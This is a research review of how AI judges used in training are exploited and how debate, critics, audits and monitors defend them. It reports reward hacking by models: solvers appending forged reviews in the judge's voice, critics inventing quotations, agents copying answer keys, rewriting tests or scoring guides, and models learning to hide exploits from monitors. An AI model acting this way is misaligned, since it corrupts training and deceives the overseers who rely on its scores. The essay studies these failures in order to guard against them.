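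Many people instead think that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss (2005) objects that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices. A common reply is that false information makes people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. This happened to the principal, who wanted to release a good model and released a bad one. The reply applies to the judge only if the judge has ends of its own.

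A third, Kantian explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that manipulators treat people as things. If a judge is a thing, there is nothing wrong with treating it as one. The explanation can apply to the principal, but Renzo's version requires a manipulator who uses the target's decisions for his or her own ends. A policy model shaped only by reward may have no ends of its own, but a company that knowingly sells a model on an inflated score does have them.

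Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. This explanation holds up best when the manipulated party is an AI judge. A customer who pays for a contract reviewer because of a false score hasn't received what they paid for, and can complain about that without settling what manipulation is. The Encyclopedia mainly questions whether every wrongful case infringes a right that we have independent reason to accept. The customer has such a right, but a member of the public who relied on a published benchmark and had no agreement with anyone may not. A model probably can't have duties to respect such rights, so the complaint is against the people who published or sold the score without checking the judge again after training.

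Only Noggle's explanation applies directly to the judge. He holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, and judges make mistakes. But a judge's mistake seems to matter only because people use its verdicts.

Most of this assumes that AI judges have no interests of their own, which some philosophers doubt. Sekatskaya's suggestion that a model could respond to its own reasons, and not only to its users' reasons, also raises the possibility that judges have interests. If a judge did have interests, the explanations based on harm and autonomy could apply to it, and researchers would need a justification for exposing it to thousands of attempts to trick it. Even then, a false verdict would wrong the judge only if it frustrated something the judge cared about, such as getting answers right, or led to something bad for it, perhaps retraining. The experiments on exploits don't settle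 whether a judge cares about anything. Someone who takes the possibility seriously has a reason to avoid needless experiments of this kind, and can still hold that a false score most clearly wrongs the principal.

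## Using debate between models to protect a weak judge

People who rely on an AI judge want fewer false verdicts, no matter who is wronged by them. One way to reduce them is debate, in which models argue opposite sides before the judge. A wrong answer then has to withstand an opponent's criticism as well as look right. Debate seems suited to a judge that weighs reasons, but it can also help a judge that plainly doesn't.

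### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train models on questions too hard for a human judge. Two models see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

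Suppose two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, instead of comparing every destination.

An example from mathematics shows how much a weak judge could gain from debate. A model states how many prime numbers there are below $2^{20}$, which is about a million. The judge can check whether one number is prime, but can't check a million. The model must also state how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The two models divide that half in the same way, and after 20 divisions a single number remains.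 The judge can then reject a false total after doing some addition and checking that one number.

Irving and colleagues generalise this result. On its own, a judge limited to quick calculations can verify answers only to problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time (the class PSPACE).

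The proof assumes that the opponent always finds the false half and that the judge gets the final check right. Neither is guaranteed in a real debate, and the method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this holds.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment in which the judge was a small image classifier that could recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one claiming the correct digit and the other a false one. The classifier identified 59.4 per cent of images correctly when it saw random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the debates. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the classifier chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second.

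Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one misled the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, much as Breakey's Anna misleads Bob with accurate reasons. Most of its successes came from falsely claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Nobody would say that the judge, a classifier, has rational agency, yet debate made it more accurate. Improved accuracy under debate is therefore not evidence that a judge has reasoning that an exploit could bypass.

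### Human and AI judges in earlier experiments

Most early experiments used reading comprehension tasks. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges, and the debates did not make the judges more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and could quote short passages from it, which the system certified as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with both human and AI judges. The table gives the percentage of questions judges got right.

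| Judges and debaters | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 50 (guessing) | 74 | 84 |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 50 (guessing) | 80 | 78 |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| AI judges judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

AI judges gained more than people from having a second debater, but were still less accurate. The gap was widest with a single adviser, when AI judges did little better than guessing and people were right in more than three-quarters of cases. Judges were no more accurate when GPT-4 debated than when it advised, partly because it was bad at lying. People were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived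 the judge 40 per cent of the time.

Khan and colleagues also selected for arguments that a model judge would find persuasive. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. The debate result is good evidence for the bet, but the judge always had some evidence that no debater could fake, because the quotations were certified.

Debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence from a story it couldn't read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. But the judge did almost as well with two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, so either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or the judge didn't benefit from the refutations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested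 judges that could see all the material and found that debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with newer AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The proportion of people with the right answer rose from 41.3 per cent before reading a debate to 57.6 per cent after. A single adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges already got most answers right before the debates, so they had less room to improve than people.

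Human judges aren't always more accurate than AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given human personas were more accurate than people, and debate worked better than a single adviser for every kind of judge.

The truth may have little advantage when nobody defends it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models could persuade people with low confidence of a falsehood as easily as of a truth. The study used conversations with a single model, so it doesn't directly test whether debate protects a weak judge, but it suggests that the protection would depend mainly on the opposing model's rebuttals.

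### Training a model against a critic

These experiments tested whether debate helps a judge decide, while Kenton and colleagues tested whether it stops a model from learning to exploit the judge. They trained a policy model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems and kept the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

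The policy model wrote a solution as the solver, then a critique of that solution as the critic. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share $r$ of the votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was $r$ and the critic's was $1-r$. For example, six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The comparison runs had no critic, so the judge read only the solution.

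On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. When the experimenters rewarded correct answers directly, it peaked at 77.3 per cent. Treating that as the best result available, the share of the gap that debate recovered was

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This 45 per cent amounts to only two percentage points, and it comes from four runs with a critic, three without and one with true labels. The more important difference is that, after peaking, accuracy stayed close to its highest level with a critic but fell without one, even as the solver's rewards kept rising. A developer who has no true answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that briefly reaches a slightly higher peak.

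Kenton and colleagues measured the quality of the verdicts by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If $D$ is the judge's discrimination, $a$ the share of answers that are correct and $p$ the share that the judge accepts, the coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = D\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

This coefficient equals the judge's discrimination when the number of answers the judge accepts matches the number that are correct. It fell steadily without a critic but held up much longer with one.

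Debate also worked when the experimenters told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. The solver did so at first, but training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. Apparently, it could win more easily by solving the problem than by hiding a mistake from a critic. This is a mild test, because training may override an instruction in the prompt more easily than a learned habit.

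### Answers in the judge's voice

When trained without a critic, the solver began writing commentary in the judge's voice, and sometimes in the voice of an imaginary critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained such commentary.

One of these answers concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question was how many different typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. Each of the other seven letters is then either left or already typed, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. But letter 9 might already be done, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can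 take any of $k+1$ places in the order or be absent from it, so the correct number is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After its wrong solution, the answer continued with a long passage in which a fake critic found no flaws and a fake judge called the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer. This exploit combines a plausible but wrong argument with a forged review.

The passage also mentioned winning and being rewarded, but the solver's instructions had used the same words, stating that it must be exceptionally legible to win and be rewarded. The model may have been echoing its prompt in a way that training happened to favour, so the mention is weaker evidence than it seems that the model was thinking about its grader.

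The judge's written evaluations shrank during these runs from about 3,000 words to 500. They became more superficial and tended to repeat the solver's steps. If the evaluations reflect how the judge reached its verdicts, training produced answers that led the judge to reason less and leave more of its ability unused.

The solver did not develop these habits when there was a critic, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge went through the solution and the critique step by step. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why debate had this effect. A critic could point out that a review was fake, but it might also have helped by keeping the judge's attention on the mathematics.

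Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge had to compare two solutions and choose the better one, the solver exploited it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

Exploits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the experimenters used only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded for true answers did much worse on unseen problems than on its training problems, while the gap was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. This is probably because a judge makes the same mistakes on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. A model might therefore need only a few exploitable problems to learn a habit that works on almost any problem.

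### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can help the judge, but it is also a second model with an incentive to mislead it. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards length. In their post about the work, they add that the solver's accuracy collapsed, as one would expect when almost all its answers get the same verdict.

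The critic also has the advantage of moving second, because it can adapt its critique to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible objection. The experimenters offset this advantage by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked, though a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, training with debate will by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

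Even with the limits, the critic was not especially honest. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some critiques identified steps the solver had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. At 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language. The default instructions told the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Another version told it to make the strongest case against the solution. Training produced the same behaviour under both sets of instructions, because the critic was rewarded either way when the judge rejected the answer.

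The experimenters then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it probably could no longer solve the problems itself. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it. Michael and colleagues' debaters couldn't have passed off invented quotations as real, because their system certified quotations.

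The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when it saw both a critique and the solver's rebuttal, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the normal judge and a critique. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, yet the weakened judge went back to examining the mathematics. Rebuttals did not help the normal judge, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable.

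The most direct evidence against the bet comes from an experiment that used true labels and trained only the critic, keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that small amounts of noise in a judge's feedback can disproportionately harm learning, which gives some theoretical support for the second explanation.

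### Why other experiments reached different results

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but exploitation of the judge got worse. The critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more of the correct ones.

A solver can improve while its judge deteriorates, because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose a critic bullies the judge into rejecting 70 per cent of correct answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones. Most verdicts on correct answers are then false, but the judge still accepts correct answers three times as often as wrong ones, so training favours correct answers. A developer who cares only about the solver could tolerate this, but the verdicts themselves would be too unreliable to use.

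Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions, so the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Training can still make a critic sound more damning when it has little left to learn about finding mistakes. The short word limits in Kenton and colleagues' experiment probably also contributed to the difference.

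Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how well judges classified answers to programming and logic problems with and without a critic, but did not train any model. The critic was free to agree with the answer, which made the comparison fairer than in the reading experiments, since no model had to defend an answer it judged wrong. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no significant difference in the other two.

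The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge checked what it said. In the unsuccessful pairings, neither condition held. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It summarised the critique instead. Debate seems to have displaced this judge's reasoning, an awkward result for a method meant to protect it. With only five pairings, though, the two conditions could simply be signs of more capable models.

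Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by selection. For each problem they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then asked what would happen if the solver picked the best of $n$ solutions by the judge's score. If $R$ is a solution's rank among $N$, with the best ranked $N$, its chance of selection is

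$$\left(\frac{R}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{R-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the judge's favourite has an 18 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 2 per cent if the choice is random. Favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's score could strengthen the critic in the same way.

Without a critic, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate on programming problems and formal proofs, though more accurate on visual puzzles. Adding a critic reduced this loss of accuracy, but favouring the most effective critiques didn't measurably reduce it further. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was little or no better than none.

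The two results may be compatible. Selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, while training can make a behavior more common, such as impersonating the judge, which was presumably rare at the start. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver learns to beat it. Arcadia Alignment also used few problems, and its results were too noisy to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic.

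| Experiment | Method | What the critic was after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Trained solver and critic together, with word limits | Rejection of the answer | Solver's accuracy held its peak and verdicts stayed reliable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | Trained solver and critic together | Rejection of the answer | Solver improved, but the judge rejected more correct answers |
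| Elasky and colleagues | No training | Free to agree or disagree | Better verdicts in three of five pairings |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among sampled answers | Lower scores for the solver, where strengthened | A critic helped, and strengthening it added nothing measurable |

### Better verdicts from two bluffers

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, because they intend to deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

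Such a critic manipulates the judge on several accounts. It fits Klenk's account because it is indifferent to whether its methods reveal reasons. Its use of bold capitals meets Gorin's condition because they don't reliably track reasons, and an invented quotation is trickery if the judge has beliefs. Yet the judge's verdicts were more accurate with the critic than without it. Both can be true because Gorin's condition applies to one party's means of influence, while the verdict depends on the whole procedure. Similarly, a trial can tend to find the truth even if both lawyers are indifferent to it. A debate may therefore contain more manipulation than a procedure with no critic and still mislead the judge less.

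Trickery may be permissible in a game where everyone expects it, as bluffing is in poker. But a poker bluff is still an attempt to make someone believe something false.

Who is being bluffed also matters. Poker players have agreed to a game in which they may all bluff each other, but an AI judge is more like a referee. Footballers who dive to win a penalty break the rules, even though every referee expects some diving. The comparison with a lawyer has a similar limit. Michael and colleagues describe lawyers as trying to win by any strategy that the rules allow. The comparison therefore excuses a one-sided critique but not a fabricated one, because the rules of a court don't allow a lawyer to invent a quotation from the other side's statement.

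The rules of debate could forbid fabrication too. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements once the other side exposes them. They also say their proposal differs from legal argument because both models may choose what to argue for, and may even agree. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer does not have that freedom.

Kenton and colleagues told their judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic had been instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. The critic's default instructions included no such order, but the warning described its later behaviour well. The weakened judge still fell for invented quotations, since a judge can expect a bluff without being able to detect it.

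The reply is more convincing when applied to the people who rely on the judge. They designed the game, expect bluffing and don't use the critic's statements. If the bluffing leaves them with a more accurate solver and its effects stay inside the game, they have little reason to object.

Definitions of human manipulation may not apply when an AI model exploits an AI judge. The solver and the critic are the same model, so discarding the critic's statements doesn't remove what the model learned by making them. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model that earns reward by cheating in one setting may become more likely to cheat in others. Rewarding a critic for inventing quotations seems to carry the same risk. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate on deception to later work. Training the critic as a separate model would reduce the risk but double the memory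 needed.

Another option is to stop making the models opponents. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that competing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with the solver, and the critics' errors were mostly approving wrong answers, rarely inventing flaws. But nobody had trained those critics to win, and Kenton and colleagues' critic also conceded often early in its training.

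## Choosing safeguards by the kind of exploit

Debate is expensive, and it does nothing to stop an agent that copies the answer key. Before choosing a safeguard, a designer needs to know how wrong answers are getting past the judge. An audit can establish this in five steps:

1. Collect answers from the policy model as it is now, and find out which are right by a check that neither the model nor the judge can see.
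2. Count the wrong answers that the judge accepts.
3. Sort the wrong answers into patterns, and count how often the model produces each one.
4. Work out how each pattern wins its verdict, and choose a remedy that blocks that route.
5. Repeat the audit during training.

### Measuring the judge against a hidden check

The hidden check may be an answer key, a set of program tests or a panel of experts, as long as it plays no part in training. The auditor should separately measure how often the judge approves wrong answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers appears accurate when the model is usually right. If a model was right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that approved everything would be 90 per cent accurate, but it would also approve every wrong answer, a false-positive rate of 100 per cent.

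Auditing the judge therefore takes more labelling when the model is good. If nine in ten of the model's answers are right, the auditor has to label about 1,000 to find 100 wrong ones. Running the judge on thousands of unlabelled answers gives a more precise pass rate but no new information about the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises evaluations for typically giving a single figure without a confidence interval. This omission matters most in small samples. If a judge accepts 5 of 50 wrong answers, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent.

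An ordinary sample may also contain few of the answers that cause problems later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, and tested their judge on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds. The judge wrongly gave credit to 1.5 per cent of irrelevant responses, 5.6 per cent of plausible wrong ones, 11.5 per cent of those with no final answer and 18.0 per cent of those written to attack it. Its 95.0 per cent accuracy on ordinary responses did not reveal the last two error rates.

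A second AI judge is a poor substitute for the hidden check, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, cites a finding that nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the kind of error matters more than the number. Random errors mostly slow training. In one experiment they describe, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. In another, the scorer approved wrong answers that contained a certain keyword. The model learned to produce the keyword, and only 0.6 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6 per cent without the flaw. An auditor should therefore look for anything the accepted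 wrong answers have in common.

### Finding the route to the verdict

Counting patterns takes fairly little computation. Lyu and colleagues tried each of their 14 patterns on 471 problems with each judge. Their audits took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 242 for all their experiments. The exposure scores correctly predicted whether the policy model would exploit the judge in eight of nine runs with held-out judges. Lyu and colleagues recommend testing the exact text the model produces, because a judge's acceptance rate for one example could differ by up to 67 points from its average for similar ones.

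An auditor with no list of patterns can start with Zhou's simpler risk score, which multiplies the judge's false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. It ranks training set-ups by how much the judge's scores are likely to inflate, but doesn't identify the cause.

The auditor can find the cause by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the judge. If the judge still accepts an answer after the auditor deletes everything relevant to the question, the answer contains a content-free trigger. If the model scores much worse in an empty workspace, it was probably using or altering the record. If the judge rejects the answer after solving the problem itself, it had an ability it wasn't using. If its own solution is also wrong, it probably can't do the task. The auditor can also test whether people share the weakness by giving them the accepted wrong answers and enough time to check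 them.

| Route | Remedy | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free trigger | A filter for empty answers, or a judge retrained to reject them | Small, though a filter may reject unusual correct answers | A new pattern starts to spread |
| Copied or altered record | A clean workspace, read-only files and fixed checks | Engineering work, and fewer tools for the agent | The agent passes a case that no honest agent could pass |
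| Plausible error that the judge could catch | The judge solves the problem first | Several times as much computation per verdict | The judge's own solutions start to go wrong |
| Plausible error that the judge could not catch | An opposing critic | A second model to train and restrain | The judge rejects more correct answers |
| Weakness that people don't share | Human spot checks | Expert time | Reviewers approve wrong answers that the auditor has planted |

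### Fixed checks for empty answers and altered records

Persuasive wording has no effect on a short program that rejects any answer without a calculation. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning pattern, another soon replaced it, so a filter should test for what a real answer contains, not just known triggers. Zhao and colleagues instead retrained the judge with additional examples, which greatly reduced the problem. Using a larger judge or asking it to reason step by step did not reliably help.

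Few tasks are simple enough for a program to check completely, so Yu and colleagues divided each task into criteria. When a criterion had a definite answer, such as a time, a model copied the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compared the two. An AI judge assessed the rest. Without the program, the false-positive rate rose from 18.0 to 21.2 per cent on attacks and from 11.5 to 15.1 per cent on responses with no final answer. Showing the correct value to the copying model did about as much harm, probably because the model could copy that value even if the response never gave it. These increases are modest, but training can reinforce the same false positive many times.

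Programs also have exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. They also report that an attacker passed the tests with a known incorrect repair on 28.5 per cent of a sample of programming tasks.

The best way to protect a record is to deny the agent access to it. Wahi used this approach in a system that improves document-review agents by rewriting their instructions. Only one component has tools, so the components that diagnose failures, draft changes and grade the drafts can't read files or apply changes. The system checks each draft against fixed rules, then with an AI grader, then by re-running all the test cases. A draft that breaks a fixed rule fails even if the grader approves it.

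Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of test cases, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six changes had passed both the fixed rules and the AI grader but made the agent worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Three included instructions to use tools the agent wasn't supposed to have. Two exceeded a limit on added examples, but the drafting model's instructions allowed more examples than that, so these two rejections resulted from a design mistake.

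Another change replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the surrounding program filled in 3 out of 5 for every item. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, because the human scores were, on average, closer to 3 than to the original judge's scores. Wahi counts this among the automatic rejections, although according to the fuller account, only a human audit caught it. Without a comparison run, we also can't tell from the total of 13 how much harm the checks prevented.

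The last rejection came from the contract case with the mistaken full stop, which the agent passed by copying the key. Wahi now plants such impossible cases. They take little effort to write and can reveal cheating even when nobody has thought of the method, but an agent that recognised them could fail them deliberately.

The fixed checks take almost no compute to run. In the one round with full records, drafting and grading a change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. But the checks don't help with some of the judge's own faults, such as treating a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term.

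### Help for a judge facing plausible errors

When a judge could solve the problem but doesn't, the remedy is to make it commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. In Zhou's experiment, this cut the false-positive rate to about 1 per cent. Zhou also trained policy models using verdicts reached this way as the reward. Over two rounds in each of three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the models did not become more accurate. The remedy also needs more computation, because the judge has to work through every problem.

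An easier change is to make the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated the quality of 54 collections of code. Four rounds of rewording the instructions had not raised the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3 per cent, but putting the reasons first raised it to 51.9 per cent. The evidence is limited, because people had scored only 15 of the collections and a model had scored the others.

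When the judge can't solve the task, an opposing critic can at least point it to a step worth checking. The critic needs word limits or a similar constraint, or it may learn to win with long, blustering arguments.

Human reviewers are worth paying for where they catch what the judge misses. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would eventually crash because it kept reserving memory and never released it, while a human expert gave it 1. Another judge praised code as defensive when it silently discarded every error. People given three minutes to check an answer about a long passage were also easily misled, so a spot check should allow reviewers enough time to reach an answer without relying on the model's argument.

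### Penalising or discarding what a monitor flags

These remedies all change what the judge sees or how it reaches its verdict. Developers can also keep the original reward and add a monitor that looks for exploits. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a model with 4 billion parameters in three settings. In programming, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In medical chat, it could agree with a patient's wrong guess. In short biographies, it could add invented facts to earn points for detail. Nobody had prompted it to do these things. The monitor was either an AI judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Each experiment used ten runs.

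On the programming tasks, simply penalising what the monitor flagged failed to stop the exploit in most runs. Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors whose mistakes were random. These did as well as the real monitors or better, even when they were less accurate. An exploit earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and the penalty was 3 points. If the monitor was right 90 per cent of the time, the average reward for an exploit was

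$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, and the monitor wrongly flagged one attempt in ten, so its average reward was

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honest work therefore earned more, but by the same arithmetic that advantage disappears once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 82 per cent. A real monitor may start above that level and then drop below it, because penalising what a monitor sees can teach a model to conceal it. In the first three runs against one AI judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Switching to another judge would therefore have recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

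Four AI judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally stayed more accurate during it. Stronger penalties suppressed more exploits, but they could also dominate the training. With the heaviest penalty, set in proportion to the monitor's suspicion score, 40 per cent of runs ended with a model that gave almost no correct answers. Dropping flagged answers from training prevented some concealment when the monitor was a probe, but none when it was an AI judge. Using easier problems also reduced exploits, probably because the model could get more reward by solving them. Without any monitor, the model learned the exploit in every run on the hard problems and in 60 per cent of runs on the easy ones.

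Wong and colleagues applied these lessons together in the other two settings. They replaced some hard problems with easier ones, made the monitors quicker to flag an answer, used a stronger judge and dropped answers flagged by the probe. In medical chat, the rate of agreeing with patients' mistakes fell by 23.2 percentage points with the judge and 22.4 with the probe, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, exploitation fell by 86.2 percentage points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. The probe detected 68 per cent of invented facts in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared in the run.

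These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning, in settings where the experimenters knew the loophole and so could measure what the monitor missed. A developer who doesn't know the loophole would need the hidden check to measure this.

### Making the judge harder to fool or the model more honest

Most of the remedies so far address the influence on the judge, so they suit accounts that define manipulation by the means of influence, such as Gorin's fourth condition. If manipulation requires intent, as in Mills's account, it makes more sense to work on the model's honesty.

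Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a way of doing this. Their lie detector is a probe trained on truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. They used it only to decide who should label the data for a reward model. An expensive labeller scored the answers it flagged, and a cheap one scored the rest. Both labellers were simulated. Under their scores, a lie beat a truthful answer about 73 per cent of the time if it went undetected and about 12 per cent of the time if it was flagged. The researchers then trained a policy model against the resulting reward model.

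When the detector was set to catch 99 per cent of lies, 34 per cent of answers from a trained model with 1 billion parameters were undetected lies. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it was 14 per cent, though that figure comes from a single run. A version without the expensive labeller gave every flagged answer a low score, and it worked about as well when the detector caught at least 90 per cent of lies.

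The main problem was the detector's false alarms. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different dataset from the one used for the task, it flagged more than 30 per cent of the truthful answers from one family of models. In the standard version, each false alarm wastes an expert's time. In the cheaper version, it counts against a truthful answer, although this did not noticeably increase deception in their tests. Every comparison also paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, which is rare in real preference data.

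A lie detector would probably not flag the model that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, because the model may simply have made a mistake rather than lied. The judge still needs to catch the error. Repairing every known fault in a judge, however, doesn't stop a policy model from looking for new ones. A developer who uses one judge to score many models therefore gains most by improving the judge, while one who trains a single model against many judges has more reason to work on making the model honest.

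Someone who counts manipulating the situation as a form of manipulation would start by safeguarding file permissions and the rules that turn a verdict into a reward. This can be the right place to start even if the judge reasons perfectly and the model has no intentions.

### Auditing again during training

Whichever safeguard developers choose, the results of their first audit can become outdated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that developers can reuse a judge's measured error rates for a new model only if those rates stay the same, and training tends to change them. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one.

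The judge's own output can't reveal such a change. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI judge helped reward a model for finding cases where software agents broke their rules. Over training, the judge's findings that an agent had changed data without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, which looked like progress. A fixed program that tested for the same violation confirmed none of them.

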